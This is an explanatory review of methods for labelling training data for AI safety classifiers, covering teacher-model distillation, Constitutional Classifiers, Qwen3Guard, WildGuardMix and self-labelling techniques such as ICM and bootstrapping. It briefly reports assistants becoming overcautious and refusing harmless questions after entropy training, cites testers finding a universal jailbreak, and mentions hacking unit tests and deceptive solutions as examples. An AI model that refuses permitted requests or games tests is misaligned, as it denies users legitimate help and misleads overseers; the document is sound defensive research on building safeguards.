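To choose a teacher, the researchers ran several guard models on their test data. Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard, had the highest macro-F1 (the plain average of the seven categories' F1 scores) at 0.517. It also had the lowest false positive rate on harmless prompts, 0.068. The 1-billion-parameter version rarely flagged self-harm or sensitive information, so it became the backup. They couldn't efficiently run models larger than 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether a larger teacher would have produced better students.

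The teacher labelled 3.4 prompts per second, taking one prompt per call and reading at most 512 tokens. It used Llama Guard's hazard codes, which the researchers converted to their seven categories. To correct two weaknesses, they added the sensitive-information label to 1,711 synthetic records that contained personal data by design, and rechecked prompts that the teacher had marked safe in two collections made up entirely of harmful requests. They resolved about 140 of these prompts with the backup model and 11 with the original datasets' labels, and dropped the remaining 90.

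The students ranged from a word-frequency model to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The test labels came from the benchmarks, not from any teacher.

| Model | Parameters | Development set (macro-F1) | Standard set (macro-F1) | Adversarial set (macro-F1) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.545 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (backup) | 1 billion | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% |
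| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 million | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| Word frequencies | – | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |

The teacher's scores here are better than in the selection run, and the paper doesn't explain why. On the standard set, the teacher scored higher than every student. On the adversarial set, DistilBERT's higher score is within the margin of error, and so is Qwen2.5's lower false positive rate (23 false alarms on 600 harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 29). The paper's conclusion presents this difference as established, but its confidence intervals support that only for the comparison with the 1-billion-parameter model.

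Deciding whether to block a prompt is easier than naming the harm. Qwen2.5 blocked 70.8 percent of the harmful prompts, and the teacher blocked 73.6 percent. Qwen2.5's precision was 99.4 percent, but that figure depends on 91 percent of the test prompts being harmful. Precision would be about 58 percent on traffic that was 7 percent harmful, as in ToxicChat, if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

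The researchers also tested which parts of the training method mattered, using TextCNN because it took little compute to train. About 68 percent of the training prompts were safe and only about 1,300 were about self-harm, so they had weighted examples of rare categories more heavily. Without that weighting, macro-F1 on the standard set fell by 0.171. Removing the label corrections raised it by 0.021, which could easily be chance in a single run.

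The students were much faster than a large guard. DistilBERT took a median of 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor. Qwen2.5 took 128 milliseconds after compression, which lowered its score on the standard set from 0.503 to 0.467.

### Choosing the label before writing the text

A developer can also reverse the order, deciding on a label first and then having a model write text to fit it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their method has five steps:

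1. People write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. "Explaining high-school chemistry" is harmless and "acquiring restricted chemicals" is harmful.
2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes queries for every category.
3. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each query.
4. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
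5. Software translates, paraphrases and otherwise varies the examples, which keep their labels.

The researchers also added automatically generated jailbreak attempts and harmless text from contractors. To change the policy, they edit the constitution and generate new data.

Markov and colleagues' classifier got worse when they labelled GPT-3's text solely by what they had asked GPT-3 to write. Anthropic's method differs partly in that its constitution also describes permitted content that is close to being prohibited. Sharma and colleagues call this essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. A classifier that sees high-school chemistry only in harmful examples could learn to block chemistry.

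In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, up from 14 percent without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7 percent more computation. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an earlier version that refused far more harmless requests. According to the paper, none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, reports that participants in a bug-bounty programme did find one.

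Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained new classifiers on data made in the same way. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the computation required. The researchers had also redesigned the system, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels. Neither paper compares these classifiers with ones trained on human labels, so the results show that labels chosen in advance can be good enough for a demanding use, but not that human labels would have been worse.

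### Qwen3Guard and labels for single tokens

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes several rounds of model labelling. In the first, the Qwen models' combined votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. The team then split the data into halves and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones, so that one was stricter than the other. Each pair labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if the two classifiers disagreed.

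A further round of relabelling used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and models trained on one half of the data again labelled the other half. This raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the task and on whether controversial text counted as unsafe. The gain was small, perhaps because the labels were already fairly good.

One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, so it needs to know where the harm begins. Suppose a reply starts with the history of a poison and gives a dose in its fourth sentence. A label for the whole reply says only that it is unsafe. The Qwen team found the starting point automatically:

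1. They cut the reply off after a given token and had several language models continue it from there.
2. The whole-text version of Qwen3Guard judged each completed reply. If at least 85 percent were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. With 20 continuations, that would mean at least 17.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, read only the text up to that token and judged whether it was already unsafe.
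4. The first token to fail both checks became the boundary. It and every later token received the reply's original label, and everything before it counted as safe.

The third step is needed because a harmless opening can lead to harmful continuations. For example, "First, gather the following" contains no harmful information, but if it follows a question about poison, most continuations might be dangerous.

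To test the result, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. The guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in almost 86 percent of cases. The team had removed replies on which the annotators disagreed, so this figure probably excludes some of the hardest cases.

Sharma and colleagues avoided having to find where a reply becomes harmful by training their output classifier to predict the whole reply's label from each prefix. This needs no token labels, but the innocent first sentence of a harmful reply is also labeled harmful in training. The classifier has to learn from other examples that replies with such openings are usually harmless.

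### Who labelled WildGuardMix

Later papers give conflicting accounts of who labelled WildGuardMix, one of the most widely used safety datasets. Zaratiana and colleagues call its training labels "human-annotated", while *Trust The Typical* (2026) says GPT-4 labelled the training part and people labelled the test part. The original paper by Rao and colleagues mostly supports the second account.

Of the 86,759 training items, 75,380 (87 percent) are synthetic. Models wrote these prompts to be either harmful or harmless, and other models were told to comply or refuse in their replies. GPT-4 then labelled the replies from the open models and moved any item that did not match its intended label. People checked only a sample of the GPT-4 labels. Another 1,888 items are real user prompts labelled by OpenAI's moderation tool, and the remaining 9,491 come from existing datasets of human-written prompts.

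Three Prolific workers judged each test item. Each worker needed an approval rate of at least 99 percent and had to agree with the researchers on at least 80 percent of a screening task. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the test items and reviewed those where its label differed from the human one. GPT-4 assigned none of the test labels, but any correction from this review would have moved the label towards GPT-4's answer, which could slightly favour GPT-4 and any classifier trained on its labels.

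### Can a student do better than its teacher?

The main objection to teacher labels is that a student can only be as good as its teacher. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues write that "the teacher is a ceiling", and their students did copy some of their teacher's labeling patterns. Only 13 of Llama Guard's 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training set had two harm categories, and the Qwen2.5 student never gave a prompt two categories on the test.

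Every model the researchers tested was also poor at recognising harmful advice. They blame the category's definition, since large and small models failed alike. But the students had all learned from the same teacher, whose own category was narrower and covered only specialised advice, so they would probably have failed even if the definition had been perfectly clear.

Random errors in a teacher's labels limit the student less than systematic ones. Suppose a teacher mislabels one fraud prompt in ten, with no pattern to its mistakes. If the student can't predict which prompts are mislabeled, it does best by labeling every fraud prompt harmful, which makes it more accurate than its teacher on those prompts. If the teacher instead marks every fraud prompt about investments as safe, the student will learn that exception as though it were part of the policy.

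WildGuard, whose training labels depended heavily on GPT-4, beat GPT-4 on one kind of text and lost on the others:

| F1 on WildGuardTest | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in direct prompts | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Harm in disguised prompts | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| Harm in replies | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Refusals | 92.4 | 88.6 |

The way the researchers made the disguised prompts probably explains much of this. They started with plain prompts intended to be harmful or harmless, then disguised them. The training labels could therefore reflect the plain prompts, whereas GPT-4 saw only the disguised versions in the test. When Rao and colleagues removed these synthetic examples from training, WildGuard's score on disguised prompts fell to 77.1, below GPT-4's.

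WildGuard also had an advantage over GPT-4, its teacher, because it was trained on examples built around the same 13 kinds of harm as the test. GPT-4 was given no list of categories and was asked only whether a request should be answered under "reasonable AI assistant policies". Part of WildGuard's lead may therefore come from GPT-4's vague instructions.

LR-Guard gives weaker evidence. When trained on WildGuardMix, it beat its teacher on Aegis 2.0 (82.28 to 81.85) and ToxicChat (69.25 to 67.98), but scored slightly lower on WildGuardMix's own test (88.87 to 89.10). Gaps this small could be due to chance. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* also used labels marking the unsafe phrases in each prompt, so the student had more to learn from than its teacher's output.

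A student can also score far below its teacher. Rao and colleagues tested two classifiers from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. HarmBench's developers had trained the classifiers to agree closely with GPT-4. On HarmBench's own replies, they scored 84.3 and 87.0, close to GPT-4's 86.1. On the replies in WildGuardTest, they scored 45.7 and 60.1, while GPT-4 scored 77.3. The classifiers had learned to match GPT-4 on one kind of text, but much of that agreement disappeared on another. Similarly, classifiers trained on social media posts do badly on chatbot replies.

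## The case for labels the model generates itself

A classifier that learns from a teacher's labels also learns the teacher's mistakes. Advocates of self-generated labels want to remove the outside labeller. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including court reports, forum rules, poison warnings and arguments about what somebody should not have said. To predict this writing well, the model probably needs some internal representation of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. If so, training the classifier only has to connect that representation to the words "safe" and "harmful", and the model itself could generate the labels for this step.

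Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call this eliciting a concept rather than teaching a new one. They also expect that people will be unable to judge much of what advanced models write. Safety labelling already has cases like this, including the specialist questions that the PKU-SafeRLHF handbook excludes.

A developer can't simply use the model's first answers as labels, though. When Wen and colleagues gave pretrained Llama models a task with no examples in the prompt, accuracy was often no better than chance. Most of the research is therefore about how to turn poor first guesses into good labels. Much of it also deals with related tasks, such as choosing the more harmless of two replies, rather than with training guard models.

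### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues propose, scores a whole set of labels by how well they fit together:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled examples. P(D) is their mutual predictability. To compute it, the software hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the results:

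P(D) = Σ ln P(label *i* | text *i*, all other labelled examples)

A log-probability is 0 when the model is certain and negative otherwise, so the best possible P(D) is 0. I(D) counts contradictions under a simple rule the researchers supply. For example, "A is more harmless than B" and "B is more harmless than A" can't both be true. The weight α started at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

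Nobody can try every possible set of labels, because 1,000 yes-or-no items have 2^1000 of them. ICM searches step by step instead:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier choices.
3. Give it the label that the model rates most likely in light of the other labelled examples.
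4. Repair any contradictions that this creates.
5. Recalculate U. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability e^(−*d*/T).

The temperature T falls as the search goes on. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being kept at the start and about a 2 percent chance after 1,000 steps. Keeping some of these changes early on is useful because each new label adds its log-probability, which is negative, to the sum, so U can fall even when the label is right.

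The small random start also matters. When the researchers labelled every example first, the search often got stuck near those initial labels. With no labelled examples, the model had too little context to identify the task. In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, starting from entirely wrong labels did only moderate damage because later steps could correct the errors.

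Once the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the same model on the labels. ICM's labels worked better as examples in a prompt than labels that were equally accurate but had random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the concept the model already has.

### Four statements about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
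2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, the model gives all four labels in a row the same probability.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) at α = 50 |
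|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row has the sensible labels. The second row reverses them, so the labels are still consistent with each other but contradict the ordinary meaning of "harmless", which makes them harder for the model to predict. The third row labels both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless, and no single idea of harmlessness explains both.

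The fourth row labels every statement true, which is nonsense, yet it has the highest score. After three "true" labels, the model can predict a fourth by copying the pattern, regardless of the statement's content. The row contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so the penalty is 4, too little to cancel an advantage of 10.8 in the other term. Even at α = 20, the all-true row would score higher, at −8.1 against −8.4.

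ICM therefore combines the penalty with a repair step. As Wen and colleagues describe it, this step takes two contradictory statements, lists the pairs of labels that obey the rule, and chooses the pair with the highest score. Once both pairs in the example obey the rule, the all-true row is ruled out and the first row scores highest. The rule must also forbid labelling both statements false, because otherwise marking everything false would satisfy it. Repairing before scoring also helps when a correct new label contradicts several wrong old ones, because the search can revise the old labels before deciding whether to keep the new one.

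When the researchers removed the consistency rule on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

Such a rule would help a safety classifier less, because it relies on comparisons that can be reversed, and a label on a single prompt has no reversed version. A developer could pair "this prompt is harmful" with "this prompt is safe", but a search could still mark every prompt harmful without contradiction, since the first statement would always be true and the second always false. Comparing prompts two at a time would make the rule useful again, but it would only rank them from least to most harmful, without showing where the policy's cutoff falls.

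Apart from their work with Alpaca, the closest Wen and colleagues came to training a guard model was training a reward model (a model that scores an assistant's replies during training) for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so they split the data into parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one part, and used that copy to relabel the part it had not seen. The assistant trained with this reward model did better on chat and safety than one trained with human labels, but worse on mathematics and code. Qwen3Guard's developers used a similar method, exchanging labels between halves of their data.

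### Contrast-consistent search and other probes

An earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logical consistency without mutual predictability. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its output). For each question, the researchers write one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe converts the activations for each version into a probability that it is true, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training minimises

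L = [*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)]² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The formula uses no true labels. Its first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and its second term prevents the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The formula also has no term for truth or harm, and Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that many other prominent features satisfy it. A probe meant to detect harmful prompts might instead separate fiction from non-fiction and still have a loss near zero. The formula doesn't show which end of the probe's scale means "true" either. Even when Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the better end and the best layer of the network for CCS, it was much less accurate than ICM on all three tasks they compared. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that on a few other datasets,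 CCS and a probe based on mutual predictability were about equally accurate, and often close to a probe trained on correct labels.

Most probes are not trained on self-generated labels. A developer usually collects prompts that people or a teacher model have already labelled, then trains the probe to predict those labels from the model's internal activations. The probe's definition of "harmful" therefore comes from the people or teacher model that labelled the prompts.

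### Bootstrapped few-shot labelling

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues reported that a much simpler method does about as well as ICM. They call it bootstrapping, because each round of predictions supplies the examples for the next:

1. The model labels a random batch with no examples in the prompt.
2. The developer puts eight of these predictions into a new prompt, four "true" and four "false", and the model labels another batch.
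3. The new predictions become the examples for a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 of them.

Between rounds, the researchers make the labels consistent. If two statements contradict each other, they label the one the model scores higher as "true" and the other as "false".

Examples help even when their labels are wrong, because they show the model what kind of task it has and what an answer looks like. Random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping with consistency closed 83 to 100 percent of that gap. Fine-tuning models on the bootstrapped labels closed 91 to 99 percent of the corresponding gap.

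Bootstrapping also takes far less compute than ICM. Each ICM step recalculates the probability of every label so far, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the dataset's size. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end graphics cards, ICM took hours to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The accuracy comparison is less reliable than the cost comparison. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code, so they used its published figures. When they ran the code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not have known to stop at the peak. The published figures have their own problem, because a stray space at the end of the prompts may have lowered them. In ICM's favour,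 Wen and colleagues report that one of them replicated the original findings on a different model with separate code.

The results changed when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples in the first experiments to about 30,000. With the larger set, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, while the self-labelling methods improved less, stayed level or fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which its own labels can't do. WildGuard's training set is almost three times as large as the 30,000-example set, so full-size guard models may well be in the range where outside labels work better. The datasets in these experiments were also roughly balanced between "true" and "false", whereas most messages to a deployed guard are safe.

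### Confidence when refusing

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, use a model's confidence as the training signal. Their method trains a chat assistant, not a classifier. They measure confidence by entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is near 0 when one token is almost certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The researchers averaged it over each reply in 1,000 jailbreak attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.477 for safe replies, mostly refusals, and 1.161 for harmful ones. Three other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

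During training, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards those with lower entropy. The training used 15,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF without their labels. The share of jailbreak attempts that Qwen2.5-7B resisted rose from 82.8 to 99.9 percent. Control runs on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that rewarding low entropy caused the improvement. Llama's score rose from 84.3 to 99.1 percent with the real reward, barely changed with random rewards, and fell to 72.1 percent when the researchers reversed the reward.

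Entropy is much weaker as a way to label individual replies. Shen and colleagues compared the entropy of safe and harmful replies and report Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics (the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions) of 0.303 to 0.569. At these values, if half the replies were harmful, the best single cut-off would sort only 65 to 78 percent of them correctly. The training works because it relies only on an average tendency across many replies.

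Nothing in the reward refers to safety, either. As training went on, the assistants became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions, so the researchers recommend stopping early or keeping the model close to its starting point. A classifier trained on its own confidence would similarly become more certain of whichever label it already preferred, even if that label was wrong.

### Agreement across paraphrases

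*Guarding the Meaning* starts from the observation that a safety classifier can classify a text differently when only the wording changes. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, although both are refusals.

The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrase a set of replies and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then chose one target score for each group of paraphrases and trained the guard to move the group's scores towards it. Using the average as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, so they chose the target based on how the scores were distributed. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th, which is slightly cautious, if the scores are roughly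 symmetrical.

| Guard model | Average label-flip rate, before and after | Accuracy on BeaverTails, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
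| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

A reply counts as flipped if at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. The averages give equal weight to three groups of replies, those the guard first rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rates for these groups were 50, 83 and 0.25 percent, so its 44.5 percent is the average of three rates and not the share of all replies that flipped. The headline accuracy gain of about 2.5 percent is relative to each guard's starting accuracy, and the average gain in percentage points is about 1.6.

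Most flip rates fell on styles that the guards had not seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. But for clearly safe replies in these styles, the rate rose from 6.5 to 10.0 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 18.9 to 26.9 percent for Granite Guardian 8B.

A guard can give every paraphrase of a text the same score and still be wrong. The method also depends on the paraphrases having the same meaning. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. Training a guard to score such pairs alike could teach it to ignore a difference that matters under the policy.

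### Scores read from the output

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, get a safety score from a chat model without training it. They prompt the model to rate how malicious a user's message is, for example from 0 to 9. Before the model writes a rating, the software reads its scores for each number, converts them to probabilities and uses those to compute a weighted average of the ratings. If the model assigns the novelist's question about poisoning 50 percent on "4", 30 percent on "6" and 20 percent on "7", the average is 5.2.

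A second prompt has the model rate how benign the message is. Suppose the average rating is 5.4. Subtracting it from 9 gives 3.6, which is on the same scale as the malicious rating of 5.2. The final score is the mean of the two, 4.4, which is just below the midpoint of 4.5, so the question gets through. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the grader, dropping the benign rating raised the false alarm rate on harmless prompts from 1.9 to 29.3 percent, and dropping the malicious rating let 48.5 percent of attack prompts through.

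The complete system let through only 2.5 percent of attack prompts, averaged over six kinds of attack. Unlike a probe, it uses the model's output and has no weights to fit. However, its prompt includes examples that GPT-5 wrote and scored and the researchers then checked. Without those examples, 70.3 percent of attack prompts got through, so the model's own judgement of maliciousness was of little use without scored examples from an outside teacher.

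The examples can even change the classifier's policy. When Zhang and colleagues added examples that treated medical advice as forbidden, the classifier blocked 94.3 percent of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, up from 0.4 percent. False alarms on non-medical prompts hardly changed. The classifier is therefore easy to adapt to a new policy, but the policy still comes from the people and the teacher model that supply the examples.

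### Self-improvement as coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why a model can improve without new labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability under the model:

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer *n* | question *n*, answers 1 to *n* − 1)

In their example, 30 percent of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and everyone else uses other sauces in various combinations. Overall, 35 percent use mustard on burgers and 35 percent use ketchup on fries, so a model that answers each question separately might choose those two. But only 17.5 percent of people use that combination, so mayonnaise for both has the higher joint probability and is the more coherent answer. Similarly, a model may label a prompt differently when that label has to be consistent with a thousand others.

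Debate between two copies of a model is an exact case of coherence optimization, and simple bootstrapping is an approximate one. ICM uses a close variant that conditions each label on all the others, not just the earlier ones. The difference affects the score of the bad labelling that marks every example "true". In Qiu and colleagues' version, the model has to predict the first "true" before there is any pattern to copy, but in a long dataset this would lower that labelling's score by only a few points.

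The theory's main condition is that the pretrained model must be a good approximation of whatever produces the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that combines coherence with N correctly labelled examples. If the correct answers take B bits to encode under the model, then with probability 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2B + 1.44

The guarantee is stronger when the correct labels take fewer bits to encode. Suppose the correct labels for 10,000 prompts take 100 bits, while random labels would take 10,000. At 95 percent confidence, the formula guarantees an accuracy of 36 percent with 1,000 labelled examples and 80 percent with 10,000.

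A related theorem shows that the prior closest to the true source of the data gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Qiu and colleagues point out that a method with the best lower bound can still perform worse than others in practice, and they have not compared the methods experimentally. They also conjecture that, with the right number of unlabelled examples, optimizing coherence alone, with no labelled examples, is equivalent to the combined method. This conjecture is the part of their work that matters most for purely self-generated labels.

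The paper's experiments also show that a model can lose some of its gains if it trains on its own labels for too long. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering school mathematics problems started at 24.9 percent accuracy. Over 40 rounds, its best score averaged 45.9 percent, but it finished at 35.6 percent. Stopping at the best round would require knowing the right answers. The paper also warns that the damage can be unlimited when the unlabelled questions come from a niche that the earlier training barely covered. Unusual rules in a company's safety policy could be such a niche.

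One of the experiments is closer to safety work. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, convincing but wrong ones. When a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much related solutions helped the model predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. The result is preliminary, because the deception was deliberate and there was only one small judge, but it suggests that a set of texts can reveal errors that a weak labeller would miss in any one of them.

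### How much outside supervision remains

All of these methods rely on information from the human text used in pretraining, which is why Qiu and colleagues call the whole process semi-supervised. That text might even contain a benchmark's answers. Wen and colleagues could not check this for Llama, but its near-chance accuracy without examples makes simple memorisation less likely.

The wording of the task also helps determine the labels. In the four-statement example, the sensible labels are more coherent than the same labels reversed only because the statements use the word "harmless". If they used a made-up word, the two sets would be equally coherent. A written policy also distinguishes the two sets, but it is longer and people have to write it.

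Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA, in their experiments and in ICM's, was based on the correct labels, a form of help that is easy to overlook. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required all of these to have the same label because all are false, so if the model recognised one as false, the rule marked the others false too. Developers could not apply that rule to unlabelled prompts.

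Earlier training on human preferences contributes more. ICM and bootstrapping start from pretrained models without it, but *Safety Instincts* needs an assistant that has already learned to refuse. That assistant refuses confidently because its developers trained it with human or model feedback. *Guarding the Meaning* starts from guard models that have already been trained. Both methods reuse old supervision, which is cheaper than buying more but preserves its mistakes.

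Outside guard models are another source. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train a reasoning model on its own replies, again to improve an assistant rather than a classifier. They begin with prompts already sorted into harmful and benign. To the harmful ones, they add an instruction stating that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. They then filter the replies with Llama-Guard-3-8B and train only on those it accepts.

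Self-generated training text closely resembles what the model would have written anyway, so it interferes less with other skills. On Qwen3-4B, harmful replies on the HarmBench test fell from 38.2 to 9.6 percent, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5 to 77.2 percent. But the sorted prompts mattered a lot. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, the researchers left out the instruction and kept a prompt only if the guard accepted all five of the model's replies. A prompt that the model handled safely 60 percent of the time would pass this filter only 8 percent of the time, so the training set would consist mostly of prompts the model already handled well. The average of the model's harmful-reply and over-refusal rates rose from 19.6 to 21.3 percent without the instruction, but fell to 4.5 percent with it.

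Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the outside guard, Llama Guard 3, limits the quality of their data. They also used it to identify harmful replies in three of their four safety tests. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful reply as safe, those replies can enter the training set and then count as safe in the results.

Wen and colleagues would also keep people involved. They suggest that people write the principles, the model labels which replies follow them, and people check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended. For a guard model, someone would have to read its labels on prompts such as the novelist's and check whether it had applied the policy's rule on fiction or a different one learned in pretraining.

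## The case for dividing the labelling between models and people

Advocates of divided labelling argue that models and people make mistakes on different prompts, so models should label the clear cases and people should work on the disputed ones. People can't read every label in a training set of 100,000 prompts, but most of those labels don't need a second reader.

The main reason to divide the labelling between models and people is cost. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes harmful content as so rare, and expert labels as so expensive, that a moderation team has to trade trustworthiness against scale and cost. Models often disagree on few enough samples to make the division worthwhile. When several language models labelled BeaverTails samples for *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent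 of them.

The argument works only if models are wrong more often where they disagree and people do better than models on those prompts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives some indirect support for the first claim. In that paper, the majority vote of several models agreed with individual human coders better than the average single model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha (which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement). Pooling would not have helped if all the models had made the same mistakes. The second claim is harder to establish, because people also disagree most on difficult texts.

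### FixMatch

The simplest division gives people a small random sample and leaves everything else to the model in training. This is semi-supervised learning. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, published a widely used version, which they tested on images. Each training step combines labelled and unlabelled examples:

1. The model learns from the labelled examples in the ordinary way, which gives a loss L_s.
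2. For each unlabelled example, the software makes a weak augmentation, a slightly changed copy such as a flipped or shifted image, and records the model's prediction.
3. If the model gives one class a probability of at least τ, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the example counts for nothing in this step.
4. The software makes a strong augmentation, a heavily distorted copy, and trains the model to predict the pseudo-label from it.

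The full loss is

L = L_s + λ × L_u, where L_u = (1/N) × Σ 1[max *q* ≥ τ] × (−ln *p*)

N is the number of unlabelled examples in the batch, *q* is the prediction on the weak copy, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the pseudo-label on the strong copy. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and λ = 1, with 448 unlabelled images for every 64 labelled ones.

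Suppose a safety classifier assigns a 97 percent probability that a lightly reworded version of the novelist's question is harmful, but only 70 percent for a heavily reworded version. With "harmful" as the label, its loss on the heavily reworded version is −ln 0.70, or 0.357. Training on the lightly reworded version alone would teach it little, because the loss there is only 0.030. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for plain pseudo-labelling.

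The sum is divided by N, the number of unlabelled examples, including those that fail the threshold. If only 45 of 448 pass, the unlabelled examples have about a tenth of the influence they would have if all passed. Early in training the model is rarely confident, so it learns mostly from the human labels. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this gives the model a natural curriculum.

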